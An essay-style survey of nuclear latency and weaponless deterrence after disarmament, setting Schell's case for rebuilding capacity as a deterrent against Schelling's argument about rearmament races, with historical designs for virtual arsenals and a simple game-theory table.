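# Nuclear Latency, Rebuilding Times and Weaponless Deterrence after Disarmament

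## What nuclear latency and reconstitution mean

Nuclear latency is the technical ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. Dozens of states have it to some degree, because the plants that make fuel for power reactors can also make the material for a bomb. Any nuclear power that disarmed would have a great deal of it. It could dismantle every warhead and still have the uranium or plutonium from them, the factories, the design records, and a workforce that had built weapons before. Strategists have argued since 1946 about whether, in a world without nuclear weapons, these remaining capabilities would keep the peace in the weapons' place, set off a race to rebuild, or matter less and less as experienced workers retired.

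Nine states now hold nuclear weapons, but abolition would require more than dismantling their arsenals. Perkovich and Acton (2009), in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, argued that every state with reactors, enrichment or reprocessing plants, uranium reserves or even transshipment ports would have to accept more intrusive inspection than it does today. They dismissed the objection that nuclear weapons "cannot be disinvented", answering that no human creation can be, yet governments have banned CFCs, the chemicals that opened a hole in the ozone layer, to great benefit. The CFC ban does show that a ban can hold while the knowledge survives. But illicit CFCs give a state no military advantage, so the example is poor evidence about what happens when a weapons ban breaks down. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, gave a grimmer precedent.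 No nuclear weapons existed in 1939, but the war that began that year lasted long enough for the United States to invent, build and use them.

### What a nuclear capability consists of

The scarce ingredient in a nuclear weapon is fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits easily, and reprocessing chemically extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both processes have civilian uses. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann wrote in War on the Rocks that a state already running an enrichment or reprocessing plant may be only a few months from a bomb.

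Turning fissile material into a weapon took more work than the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, had expected. They thought the material itself would be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ultimately needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, as Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recounted in The Independent. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, written for the CIA's journal, lists mostly practical requirements: chemists, computing power, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions able to run a very large construction project.

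Part of the skill needed to build nuclear weapons is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and never fully record in documents. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses Spinardi and MacKenzie's distinction between explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and so stored and copied, and tacit knowledge, which has not been, and perhaps cannot be, expressed that way. An archive can hold the drawing of a component and the recipe for its alloy, but machinists learn from each other on the job how to tell a good casting from a bad one, and that judgement is lost if nobody is doing the work.

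A finished warhead still needs an aircraft or missile to carry it, and a chain of command that can order its use and prevent unauthorized use. Disarmed states would presumably keep some bombers and missiles for conventional war, but nuclear command is harder to improvise. Schelling says the United States needed a couple of decades to work out how to keep its nuclear forces under proper control and reasonably safe from surprise attack. A government that rebuilt five bombs in a hurry would have neither that control nor that protection.

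### Latency, reconstitution and breakout

Writers define nuclear latency differently. Whitlark and Mehta's *Hedging Our Bets* (2019) defines it narrowly, as possession of a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. By that test, 32 states have had it at some time, beyond the 10 that went on to obtain weapons (including South Africa, which later gave its bombs up). Counts based on general scientific and industrial skill are higher. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), by Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, cites a 1997 estimate of perhaps 40 technically capable states. Ford later called latency real but "somewhat slippery" in New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*. Latency is hard to define because it comes in degrees. A country with a pilot plant and a country with tonnes of separated plutonium both have it. A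 threshold state has high latency but stops short of building a weapon.

Reconstitution means rebuilding nuclear weapons after giving them up or cutting their number. Ford points out that the "re" covers two different events: a nuclear power enlarging an arsenal it had been shrinking, and weapons reappearing in a world that had none. Breakout means leaving or violating an agreement to acquire a forbidden capability.

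Breakout and reconstitution can happen together or separately. If the nuclear powers disarmed under a treaty and one of them secretly started making warheads, it would be doing both. A neighbour that did the same but had never had the bomb would only be breaking out, since it would have no arsenal to rebuild. A former nuclear power that rebuilt because the treaty allowed it to respond to another state's cheating would be reconstituting without breaking out. Weaponless deterrence, which means discouraging attack by the prospect that the victim will build weapons, depends on this kind of response. A state that wants to respond quickly may keep a virtual arsenal, which is a set of weapon components or production capacity kept on purpose so that the state can assemble weapons within a known time.

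### A schedule instead of a yes or no

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. Two years later, in an article titled "Who Will Have the Bomb?", Schelling asked whether India now had the bomb. He concluded that people who said so meant India had the experts, laboratories and equipment to produce a weapon if it chose, not necessarily that it had one in storage. He compared this to Switzerland's army, which the Swiss did not really have but could have the day after they decided to. The useful answer for any country is therefore a schedule of how many weapons it could have ready by what date, and of what explosive power. The United States took about five years to build its first two. Schelling guessed in 2009 that India might need a few weeks or less to build more, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

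*N(t)* is the number of usable weapons that a government could have *t* months after it decides to arm. The rebuilding time for *n* weapons is the smallest *t* at which *N(t)* reaches *n*. Disarmament makes *N(0)* equal to zero but does not determine the later values of *N(t)*, which the country's neighbours will study.

How close a state is to the bomb depends on how many bombs are meant, and by when. A disarmed state that had hidden enough plutonium for three bombs might assemble them in two months, but then wait a year for more. Its rival might need six months to get started, but then produce ten a month. The first state would lead for about half a year and be far behind soon after. Proposals for virtual arsenals also differ in number and timing. Michael Mazarr, whose 1997 volume on the subject Ford quotes, had in mind a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Analysts at the RAND Corporation,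 an American research institute, wrote of many hundreds or even one or two thousand within months, in addition to a small permanent force.

The schedule assumes that nobody interferes with the rebuilding. An enemy that bombs the enrichment plant changes the schedule, and if inspectors never find a state's hidden fissile material, outsiders can't know what the schedule is. Schelling thought that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

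### Deterring with weapons that do not exist yet

Deterrence means persuading a potential attacker that attacking is not worth it, either because the attack will fail or because punishment will follow. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, gives it three requirements:

- **Capability.** The defender must be able to deny the attacker its gains or make it pay.
- **Credibility.** There must be some chance that the defender will carry out the threat.
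- **Assurance.** The attacker must believe that it will escape punishment if it holds back.

Scholars often leave assurance unstated, although Schelling explained in 1966 that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only with the implied promise "And if you stop I won't." The strength of a threat is the product of capability and credibility. An attacker discounts the severity of punishment by the chance that it will come, so even a threat that the defender would probably not carry out can deter if the punishment is terrible enough.

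In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, publicly made a threat based on nuclear latency. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing facility at a research institute near Belgrade. Kukoč warned that the country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked, but not if others kept the peace, and said the choice depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

Assurance is the easy part of deterrence for a state that already has nuclear weapons. Nobody in Washington expects an unprovoked Russian nuclear strike so long as the United States leaves Kaliningrad alone. For a latent state, assurance may be the hardest part. In War on the Rocks, Fuhrmann describes the political scientist Tristan Volpe's argument that the closer a country is to a bomb, the harder it is to convince others that it won't build one. A latent state's capability also deters less because its weapons would arrive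 late, and an attacker may hope to win the war or wreck the plants before the first one exists.

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by arming or striking first. In *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, Kurita describes strategic stability between nuclear-armed rivals as crisis stability combined with the absence of any incentive for either side to expand its arsenal. Without weapons, these two conditions merge, because the first move in a crisis would be to build them. James Acton (2016) accordingly treats virtual arsenals as more stable the less reason states have to rearm merely from fear that an adversary might.

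Critics of virtual arsenals usually illustrate the danger with the summer of 1914. Ford explains that the German war plan depended on winning major victories before Russia finished mobilising its larger army, so one power's decision to mobilise amounted to a decision for general war. Cold War planners drew a lesson from such cases that is hard to apply. According to Schelling, they wanted crisis preparations to be both unnoticeable, so as not to alarm the enemy, and so visible that the enemy could see when they were not happening.

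Gavin (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that stability and coercion conflict, and that Schelling, like the United States, pursued both. Schelling is the person most often credited with the concept of strategic stability, but Gavin notes that during the Berlin crisis of 1961 he also sent President Kennedy a memo that proposed using nuclear weapons to raise the level of risk and so win a bargaining contest. Latency has the same problem. To frighten an enemy with its ability to rebuild, a government needs rebuilding to look quick and likely, but to keep a crisis calm, it needs rebuilding to look slow and unnecessary.

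### What "zero" can mean

People who all favour "zero" nuclear weapons can want quite different things. Ford lists six possible meanings:

- A few countries keep a handful of weapons, which virtual deterrence and defensive systems have made more or less useless.
- Weapons exist, but nobody deploys them.
- No nation owns any, though an international body might.
- No weapons exist, and some ability to produce them remains indefinitely.
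- No weapons exist, and international bodies monitor or suppress the enabling technology so that nobody ever rebuilds.
- Nobody even wants them any more.

Some of these are compatible with many warheads in storage. Where no weapons exist, the remaining choice is whether to keep or suppress the ability to produce them, and a treaty could not fully do both.

Ford also separates latency by its origin. In Tier One, a state deliberately maintains the capability to deter or to hedge, while in Tier Two the capability is a by-product of civilian nuclear industry. The United States already practises something like Tier One while still armed. The Obama administration said in its 2010 nuclear review that modernised weapons plants would let the country hold fewer spare warheads. Japan is the obvious case of Tier Two, but its latency has still had political effects. After North Korea's first nuclear test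 in 2006, the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance, and the Japanese foreign minister then declared that Japan was not considering nuclear arms.

The distinction matters because Tier One needs budgets and staff. Harald Müller, a German disarmament scholar whom Ford cites, objected that these "arsenal-keepers" would have an interest in preventing final abolition. A treaty could forbid Tier One programmes, but Tier Two would remain unless states also gave up enrichment and reprocessing. An inspector looking at a centrifuge cannot tell which tier it belongs to.

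### Where the three positions part

Jonathan Schell, a disarmament advocate, argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could deter attack in place of the weapons themselves. Thomas Schelling instead expected any serious crisis to start a race to rearm, and thought the winner would have strong reasons to strike. A third option is to let the ability to rebuild decay. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes "unmaking" a weapons complex by unravelling its network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions and allowing tacit knowledge to erode.

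Schell and Schelling both assume that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons will last and that states could use it. They disagree about whether a punishment that arrives weeks or months late still deters, and whether the side that rebuilds first benefits. Ritchie's approach casts doubt on their shared assumption. If skills die out, rebuilding takes longer, which weakens states' ability both to deter and to race, though a state whose skills faded more slowly than its rivals' would have an advantage. Evidence can settle only part of this, because the historical record consists of latent states living among armed ones. As Fuhrmann observes, a world in which every nuclear power has disarmed is hypothetical, so the argument about it has had to rely mostly on logic.

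## The case that the ability to rebuild can replace weapons as a deterrent

Jonathan Schell's *The Abolition* is the best-known argument for weaponless deterrence, but the idea is almost as old as the bomb. A board of consultants to the American State Department finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima. The board thought a treaty that only outlawed the use of atomic weapons was unrealistic, and that adding international inspectors would still be inadequate. It recommended that an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, take over everything dangerous: uranium supplies, the plants that make fissile material, and research on atomic explosives. Governments could still run safer reactors and laboratories under licence.

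### A balance of plants

The Authority's plants would have to be in some country, and that country's army could seize them. The consultants didn't think the Authority could prevent this. They wrote that a United Nations guard might be desirable but would be little more than a token. The existing situation was no better, because the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos were all in the United States, so every other government had to trust American intentions or start a secret programme of its own.

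The consultants proposed putting similar plants in several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs and make bombs too, so the first would gain no advantage. The Authority's charter would distribute the plants by strategic need, even though countries short of coal or rivers would want them for the large amount of useful power they produced. A government could choose where within its borders a plant went, and it might bid for the safer reactors on roughly commercial terms. The consultants expected this balance to protect nations even if the United Nations collapsed, since it depended only on where the factories and stockpiles were.

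They also wanted to slow down any government that attempted a seizure. The Authority would keep stocks of fissile material small and, where possible, diluted or "denatured" (treated to make them unsuitable for bombs). They estimated that, under those conditions, a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war.

The delay was useful, but the scheme depended more on a seizure being obvious. Everyone would know on the first day that soldiers had occupied an international plant, so other countries could start building weapons at once and finish at about the same time. A secret plant would give no such warning, which is one reason the consultants insisted that the Authority get control of the world's uranium before it did anything else. The balance also did not directly help a country without plants, which would have to hope that a friendly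 power matched the seizure on its behalf.

No government ever tried the plan. In the chapter on the transition, the consultants assured American readers that if the plan broke down early, the United States would be in a favourable position because plants would still be on its territory. The Soviet government presumably found this less reassuring. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, Baruch amended it, and the Soviet Union rejected the amended version.

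The idea then largely disappeared for a generation, although Ford finds a similar one in the work of Herman Kahn, an American strategist notorious for thinking through nuclear war in detail. Kahn wrote in 1960 that industry ready to mobilise for war would be especially valuable under an arms control agreement. In 1984 he explained that a country that can respond quickly to cheating makes cheating unprofitable, and can therefore sign agreements that would otherwise be too risky. But Kahn was writing about a United States that still had nuclear weapons, whereas Schell proposed in the same year to give up the weapons and rely on the ability to respond alone.

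### Schell's argument step by step

Schell started from an observation in his earlier book, *The Fate of the Earth*. As McFarlane (1984) explained in a review of *The Abolition*, removing warheads from their missiles moves the world away from annihilation by the time it takes to put them back, and dismantling the warheads moves it further away, by the months or years needed to rebuild them. In *The Abolition*, Schell used the same delay to reassure governments that if disarmament broke down, they could return within that time to the military security they were used to.

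The argument about deterrence, which Ford reconstructs with long quotations from the book, can be put in five steps:

1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons.
2. States that disarm can therefore rebuild, and the treaty should let them prepare to do so.
3. If one state breaks the treaty and builds an arsenal, the states it threatens will build arsenals too.
4. The violator then faces roughly the balance of terror that existed before disarmament, so it has gained nothing lasting.
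5. A government that can foresee all this has no reason to start.

The first step, that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons is permanent, usually appears as an objection to disarmament. Schell argued that this knowledge would keep a disarmed world stable: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." But a factory would be a better deterrent than an equation, because it might help a country that needs bombs by next month and an equation would not. Someone could therefore accept the first step and still doubt the second, that a disarmed country could use its knowledge in time. For this reason, Schell wanted the treaty to permit and regulate "considerable preparations" for making nuclear arms, with each major power at a defined level of readiness.

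Schell's position is stronger on the third step than it first looks. Ordinary nuclear deterrence relies on a threat that is close to suicidal to carry out, because a country that retaliates with nuclear weapons can expect more of them in return. A threat to build weapons if a rival does is much easier to believe, and governments did this throughout the Cold War. In the terms of the previous section, weaponless deterrence gives up some capability, because the punishment comes late, but gains some credibility. It loses part of that credibility if the violator rearms first and threatens to attack any country that follows, which is the core of Schelling's objection.

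Step four is the hardest. Suppose the violator needs *a* months to build a useful arsenal, the threatened state needs *b* months, and the threatened state decides to respond *s* months after the violator starts. The violator then has the only nuclear weapons in the world for *s* + *b* − *a* months. If that number is zero or less, it never has a monopoly.

If the two sides are equally fast, *a* and *b* cancel out and the monopoly lasts for *s* months, as long as the secret. For example, if both need six months and the victim finds out after two, only the violator has weapons for two months. Under the 1946 scheme a seizure would be public, so both *s* and the monopoly would be close to zero. In the worst case, the violator keeps its secret until its weapons are finished, so *s* equals *a* and the monopoly lasts for *b*, the victim's entire rebuilding time. A government that had hidden some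 old warheads would get the same *b* months from the day it revealed them.

This explains why Schell wanted rebuilding to be fast. According to a reader's letter in The New York Review of Books, he hoped that technical experts could assure governments of rearming in about a month. With *b* at one month, even a perfectly executed secret programme yields a monopoly of only one month. (Like any rebuilding schedule, this one assumes that the factories survive.)

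The only nuclear monopoly in history offers mixed evidence on whether a violator could gain something lasting in a month. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and could not stop the Soviet Union from testing one in 1949, so a government might conclude that a monopoly brings little advantage. But in the first month of that monopoly, the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which could not respond in kind, and the war ended within days. Schell's fourth step looks sound if the violator wants permanent dominance over other great powers, but weaker if it wants to win one war.

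Defences would help a little. According to The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, Schell proposed freezing existing arsenals, then abolishing them by agreement, and finally adding strategic defences, meaning systems that stop incoming missiles or bombers. A defence that thousands of missiles would overwhelm might stop an attack by ten. A violator would then need a larger arsenal, which takes longer to build and is harder to hide. But the violator could have defences too, which would slow the other side's response in the same way, so most of the benefit comes from the greater chance of detection.

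The fifth step assumes that governments weigh consequences before acting, which they sometimes don't. Existing deterrence rests on the same assumption, with thousands of finished weapons ready for use if it is wrong. Schell called his proposal an extension of deterrence that would greatly reduce its most terrifying features without removing them. He was addressing people who already trusted deterrence, and they can't reject his version just because it needs rational leaders. They have to show that the time needed to rebuild weapons affects whether deterrence works.

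### Why Schell thought a world government unnecessary

Many people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons had thought that it would take a world government. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser on defence to the British government, reviewed Schell's book for The New York Review of Books in 1984 and described Schell as trying to find a way between two camps. Einstein, in the first camp, held that the danger would last until a world government abolished sovereign states. The second camp, represented by Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists, relied on the fear of retaliation for safety, which seemed to mean keeping the weapons.

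After disarmament, a world government would have had to punish cheats and settle the disputes that countries otherwise fight over. Schell thought that states could deal with cheats themselves, without a world police force, because each would know that a breakdown of the agreement would benefit nobody. He proposed to leave the disputes unsettled. Nuclear deterrence had already produced a political stalemate among the great powers, and he wanted the treaty to freeze the status quo.

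Zuckerman asked whose status quo Schell meant, and who would preserve it. These are reasonable questions, because a country that considers its present borders unjust has little reason to help preserve them. McFarlane objected that Schell relied on the violator's fear of shame before the international community, and saw no sign that superpowers worry about shame when they build weapons. This objection would be decisive if shame were the main sanction, but the argument from self-interest does not depend on shame.

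Zuckerman otherwise found little in the book except advice to "agree to agree". John Clarke, the reader from the Bronx whose letter mentioned the one-month target, protested that Zuckerman had ignored Schell's argument and asked him to answer it. Zuckerman replied that he had no answer. He wrote that the nuclear powers were not prepared to dismantle their weapons, partly because a country that had got rid of them all could not possibly rearm in about a month. He gave no calculation to support this, but if he was right, the case for abolition without a world government is much weaker.

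Schell still wanted larger political change. A later New Republic essay on his work describes a plan to abolish nuclear weapons in the short term and national sovereignty eventually. In 1984 he claimed that the weapons could be abolished first.

Schell's emphasis had shifted by 2009. In *The Power of Abolition*, a response to Perkovich and Acton, he distinguished small violators from large ones. He expected the great powers, once committed to disarming, to unite against any smaller state that held out, and to use military pressure if necessary. But if Russia were the violator, he thought the United States and others could only return to nuclear arms. Rearmament therefore remained the final sanction, at least among great powers. He also wanted states to continue with steps "below zero" after the last warhead was gone, and to make possession of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity. If those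 steps included closing weapons plants, they would lengthen *b* and so weaken the response that his earlier argument depended on.

### Later designs for a virtual arsenal

After the Cold War other writers brought the idea closer to military planning. Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, two defence consultants, argued in an unpublished paper of 1990 that a demonstrated ability to produce a weapon is "a product in its own right". They suggested that the United States keep small standing forces and develop further systems until they were a known time away from deployment, then hold them there. Rivals would see that they had nothing to gain from resuming a build-up. The paper was about armaments in general, but Gold and Wagner noted that some countries already seemed to manage their nuclear research this way.

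The RAND analysts applied similar thinking to nuclear weapons in a 1993 study for the US Air Force. Under their "virtual abolition," the major powers would accept intrusive international inspection but keep a small nuclear force to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands. They would also keep the capacity to produce more weapons as a hedge against breakout.

Michael Mazarr, who proposed virtual nuclear arsenals in 1995 and edited a volume on them in 1997, wanted countries to take every weapon out of operation but fully dismantle few of them. Countries would keep missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and even warheads in storage, so they could reassemble weapons quickly. James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, said in 1993 that for India and Pakistan the difference between assembled weapons and weapons a few days from assembly was "a very small distinction". If so, Mazarr's arsenals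 would deter almost as well as assembled weapons, but they would also differ little from them.

Michael O'Hanlon made his proposal after interest in abolition had revived. In 2007, four American elder statesmen, George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, had called for a nuclear-free world. The historian Martin Sherwin, in Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin*, said that Schell's thinking was the basis for their appeal. O'Hanlon, who also acknowledged a debt to Schell, called himself a friendly sceptic. In Brookings' *The Vision of Nuclear Disarmament* (2010), the opening chapter of his book, he recommended dismantling all nuclear weapons without promising that they would be gone forever.

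O'Hanlon's treaty would let a country withdraw temporarily and rearm if a threatening state had committed a proven nuclear violation, or a strongly suspected one that inspectors could not resolve. Other grounds would be an advanced biological weapons programme or an extremely threatening build-up of conventional forces by a major power. The withdrawing country would carry the burden of proof and present its case to the UN Security Council. A contact group of states with different political outlooks, which for the United States might include Brazil and India, would examine sensitive intelligence and give an independent opinion. Neither body could veto the country's decision to rearm. O'Hanlon reasoned that a country facing a mortal threat would break a treaty that forbade it to respond, so it was better to write the exception down in advance.

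Schell's factories are meant to deter other countries from building nuclear weapons. With these exceptions, O'Hanlon's right to rearm would also deter threats from germ weapons and tank armies, so it would preserve more of what nuclear weapons do now. But a government could legally start rebuilding even if no other country had built or kept a nuclear weapon, and its rivals would have to decide whether to believe its reasons. O'Hanlon wanted to wait for better conditions partly because any move to zero would be destabilising. He thought that governments should first do most of the second job of a world government by largely resolving the disputes most likely to cause a great-power war, including those over Taiwan, Kashmir, and Russia's relations with Georgia and Ukraine.

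The designs differ most in how much they leave in place and how soon the weapons could return:

| Design | Weapons remaining | What is kept | Who keeps it | Speed of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of plants, 1946 | None | Plants and small stocks of fissile material | An international authority, in several countries | A year or more for a militarily important number |
| Schell, 1984 | None | Knowledge and regulated preparations for manufacture | The major powers, each at an agreed readiness | About a month, he hoped |
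| Gold and Wagner, 1990 | Small standing forces | Systems developed and halted short of deployment | The United States | Different for each system |
| RAND, 1993 | A few for each major power | Production capacity | The major powers | Hundreds to 2,000 weapons within months |
| Mazarr, 1997 | None operational | Warheads, missiles, guidance sets and fissile material | The existing nuclear powers | A few dozen within days or weeks |
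| O'Hanlon, 2010 | None | A legal right to rearm; civilian fuel and waste | Countries facing a listed threat | Bomb material within months |

A treaty that lets only the former nuclear powers keep the ability to rebuild would preserve a milder form of the old hierarchy. Perkovich and Acton reported that some disarmament activists dislike virtual arsenals for this reason, since the many states that never had nuclear weapons already resent the inequality. The German scholar Müller would tolerate virtual arsenals only as a step towards a more genuine zero. The 1946 plan avoided part of the problem by giving ownership to everyone, but its strategic balance still favoured the countries important enough to host a plant.

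Allies such as Japan and Turkey, which have no nuclear weapons and rely on American ones, raise a different problem. In a disarmed world, the United States would be promising to build weapons on an ally's behalf and, if necessary, use them. Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, two American physical scientists, discussed the protection of allies in a 2010 paper on deterrence without nuclear weapons. Ford describes them as fairly favourable to reconstitution, but they wrote that it was not yet clear whether a world with no nuclear weapons was compatible with strategic stability. An ally a few days' march from a hostile army has good reason to care whether its protector needs a week or a year to rebuild. If rebuilding takes a year, the ally may prefer a capability of its own.

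The United States has already accepted a limited version of the argument. After the START treaty of 1991, it cut its deployed forces but kept a large reserve of warheads in case relations soured again. The Clinton administration adopted this as a "lead and hedge" strategy in 1994. The Bush administration then planned to rely on production plants instead of spare warheads, and Obama's 2010 review continued that shift. In 2007 Ford himself, speaking for the Bush administration in Nagasaki, suggested that the ability to rebuild might have to be part of deterring breakout from a world with no nuclear weapons, which apparently surprised some disarmament activists. This endorsement came from people responsible for a nuclear arsenal, but their government had thousands of warheads and meant to keep many of them, so using factories in place of spare warheads was a much smaller risk than using them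 in place of the last ones would be.

### What the delay buys

Supporters of weaponless deterrence claim that it would reduce accidents, prevent launches on false warning and give leaders more time to decide. Clarke's letter described the benefit as a retreat from "the accidents and momentary passions that threaten to push us over" the brink. Some of these benefits don't depend on how long rebuilding would take.

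A country with no assembled weapons would have fewer accidents, because a finished bomb can go off by mistake and a rogue crew can fire an armed missile. This benefit depends much more on what the country keeps than on whether rebuilding takes a month or a year. Mazarr's design would prevent an accidental launch, but it would leave warheads in storage that someone could steal. Schell's and O'Hanlon's designs would leave no warheads, though a thief might still find fissile material. Some of the danger would also return during a crisis, when engineers would be assembling weapons in a hurry and officers would be improvising the controls on them.

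A rebuilding time of three days prevents a launch on false warning as well as one of three years would. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president who sees one on a radar screen has minutes to decide whether to fire before it lands. If the president's own weapons are disassembled and take three days to put together, everyone will know whether the radar was wrong before any weapon is ready to fire.

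However, a disarmed world would have its own false warnings, in the form of mistaken intelligence reports that a rival has started to rebuild. A longer rebuilding time would help less with this than one might expect. If both sides rebuild equally fast and the report is true, each week spent checking it adds a week to *s*, and therefore to the rival's monopoly, whether rebuilding takes a month or a year. O'Hanlon's contact group would have to work under this time pressure. His willingness to let states rearm on strong suspicion would limit the delay, but states would sometimes rearm when their rival had not started to rebuild.

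Only the third benefit, time to decide, grows steadily with the delay. Mazarr's design would give leaders days before they had usable weapons, Schell's about a month, and the plan of 1946 a year or more. In a year an angry government can calm down, lose an election or negotiate. But if other states need a year to rebuild, a successful secret programme could leave them defenceless for that long. A one-month delay reduces that danger but leaves less time to decide. Better detection eases this trade-off, because a violator caught early gets only a short monopoly even if rebuilding is slow. But critics such as Kenneth Waltz and Schelling doubted that governments would use the time to calm down.

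## The case that a disarmed world would race to rearm

Schelling agreed with Schell that disarmed states could rebuild nuclear weapons and would prepare to do so, but he expected the preparations to help cause a nuclear war. In 2009 he complained that none of the new advocates of abolition had explicitly asked why a world without nuclear weapons should be safer than a world with some. He said hardly anyone questioned the goal, and listed two exceptions: an article by Harold Brown and John Deutch, who called nuclear disarmament a fantasy, and a paper by the political scientist Charles Glaser on the instability of small numbers of weapons.

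### How a war would start the race

Schell's argument was about a state that cheats on the treaty. Schelling's applies even when two countries have kept the treaty but are about to fight a conventional war over something else.

Each government knows that the other could build nuclear weapons and that a long war would give it time to do so. In September 1939 the United States had almost none of the munitions it later used in the Second World War, as Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) excerpts. Being nearly disarmed slowed the country down but did not keep it out of the war. A government in a disarmed world therefore has to ask whether its enemy will start rebuilding when war breaks out or looks likely. If the enemy probably will, the government should start too, preferably first.

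Governments would rush to rearm because the first with usable weapons could attack or coerce its enemy. Schelling thought it could bomb the enemy's weapons plants, keep building, and demand surrender. It could threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy stopped rebuilding and let in teams to hunt for its scientists, laboratories and hidden plutonium. Or it could strike at the enemy's leaders. A government could sincerely describe any of these as self-defence, since it would be preventing the enemy from doing the same a few weeks later. Schelling wrote that people still speculate about whether, if Germany had held out longer, the United States should have dropped a bomb on Berlin and demanded entry for inspectors to find and destroy the German nuclear programme.

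Fear of losing such a race would also affect how governments behave in peacetime. Schelling thought that a responsible government would make sure in advance that it had fissile material for a crisis, and would assume that other responsible governments had done the same. It would plan and practise rapid rebuilding. It would also prepare to attack foreign nuclear sites, and finding them would be its spies' highest priority. Schelling expected the United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps a dozen other countries to do this, and called the result "a nervous world".

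He allowed that something like Schell's deterrence might operate, since former nuclear powers could let it be known that they would promptly match any rearmament. But a government might respond to an enemy's rearmament by hurrying to build one weapon and using it on the enemy's nuclear plants. That weapon would not restore the balance Schell expected from the second state's rearmament, and the state building it would just be joining the race late.

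Schelling had been writing about the problem since 1962, when Foreign Affairs published his article "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". Ford takes the passage about the nervous world as a summary of that article, but it summarizes the argument of the 2009 essay, and Schelling's argument in the 1960s was more conditional. In the extracts on Isegoria, he writes that unequal lead times in nuclear rearmament "could be decisive", because the side that expected to be first to a few dozen megatons would expect to dominate. More generally, he thought that the likelihood of war depended on how much a side gained by moving first, and that governments could choose forces that kept this gain small.

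By 2009 he wrote as if the reward in a disarmed world would always be large. The earlier position is easier to defend. It is also compatible with Schell's argument, because a treaty's designers can try to make lead times equal and factories hard to destroy.

### What 1914 does and does not show

Schelling's model of a dangerous crisis was the summer of 1914. He explains in the passages on Isegoria that railways and army reserves let countries move an entire army to the frontier in a few days, with its horses, fodder, bandages and telephones. An army that arrived first could exploit the enemy's unreadiness. The timetables were so intricate that stopping a mobilization partway would have caused chaos. Neighbours also could not tell whether a country was preparing to attack or to defend itself, because both required the same steps.

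Russia's choices in July 1914 show how mobilisation trapped governments. Full mobilisation was a prudent precaution against a German attack, but it would threaten Germany and might provoke German mobilisation in return. Mobilising only against Austria would not threaten Germany, but it would leave Russia exposed if Germany attacked anyway, because the Russians could not convert a partial mobilisation into a full one. A former nuclear power could face a similar choice. If it built ten weapons as a precaution, its rival would have to consider that many more might follow, and if it built none, it might soon be helpless.

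Rebuilding ought to be calmer than mobilisation in some ways. The armies of 1914 needed days, while a weapons programme might need months, leaving time for several rounds of diplomacy. Reopening a plant does not put soldiers on anyone's border, and engineers can stop work for a week without wrecking the programme. But coming second is more dangerous in a nuclear race. France and Russia were not ready first in 1914, and both could still fight for years, whereas a state that rebuilt second might lose its plants and any chance of catching up.

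Schelling imagined a variation on 1914 in which the major countries were all islands, as Britain was, each separated from its most worrying enemy by a hundred miles of rough water. An invader would have had to send troopships across the sea, and the defender would have had time to meet them. The powers could still have mobilised, but none would have gained by rushing.

A disarmed world would resemble the islands if countries could not attack each other's weapons plants, and the continental railways if every plant were an easy target. Schelling thought that high explosives, commandos or saboteurs could be enough to destroy a plant without nuclear weapons. If so, each side would concentrate on destroying the other's nuclear facilities and protecting its own, as players do with the king in chess.

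Schelling also conceded that some instability can make governments careful, just as a canoe can be safer than a rowing boat if the passengers behave better in it. If any crisis in a disarmed world might turn nuclear, leaders would have a strong reason to avoid crises. But this caution depends on leaders understanding the danger. Schelling quoted the historian Michael Howard on how little the leaders of 1914 understood the mobilisation systems they relied on. A president who had grown up decades after disarmament might know just as little about a race to rebuild nuclear weapons.

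### A two-state game

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the role of the reward for speed. Two disarmed states, A and B, are in a crisis. Without knowing the other's choice, each must decide whether to hold back or race to rebuild. The table shows only A's payoffs because the game is symmetric.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 | −8 |
| **A races** | 3 | −2 |

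If neither state races to rearm, the treaty survives and each gets a payoff of 4. A state that races alone gains a temporary monopoly but bears the cost of rearming and destroys the treaty, so it gets 3. Its unarmed rival gets −8. If both race, each gets −2, because the old balance of terror returns after a dangerous few months.

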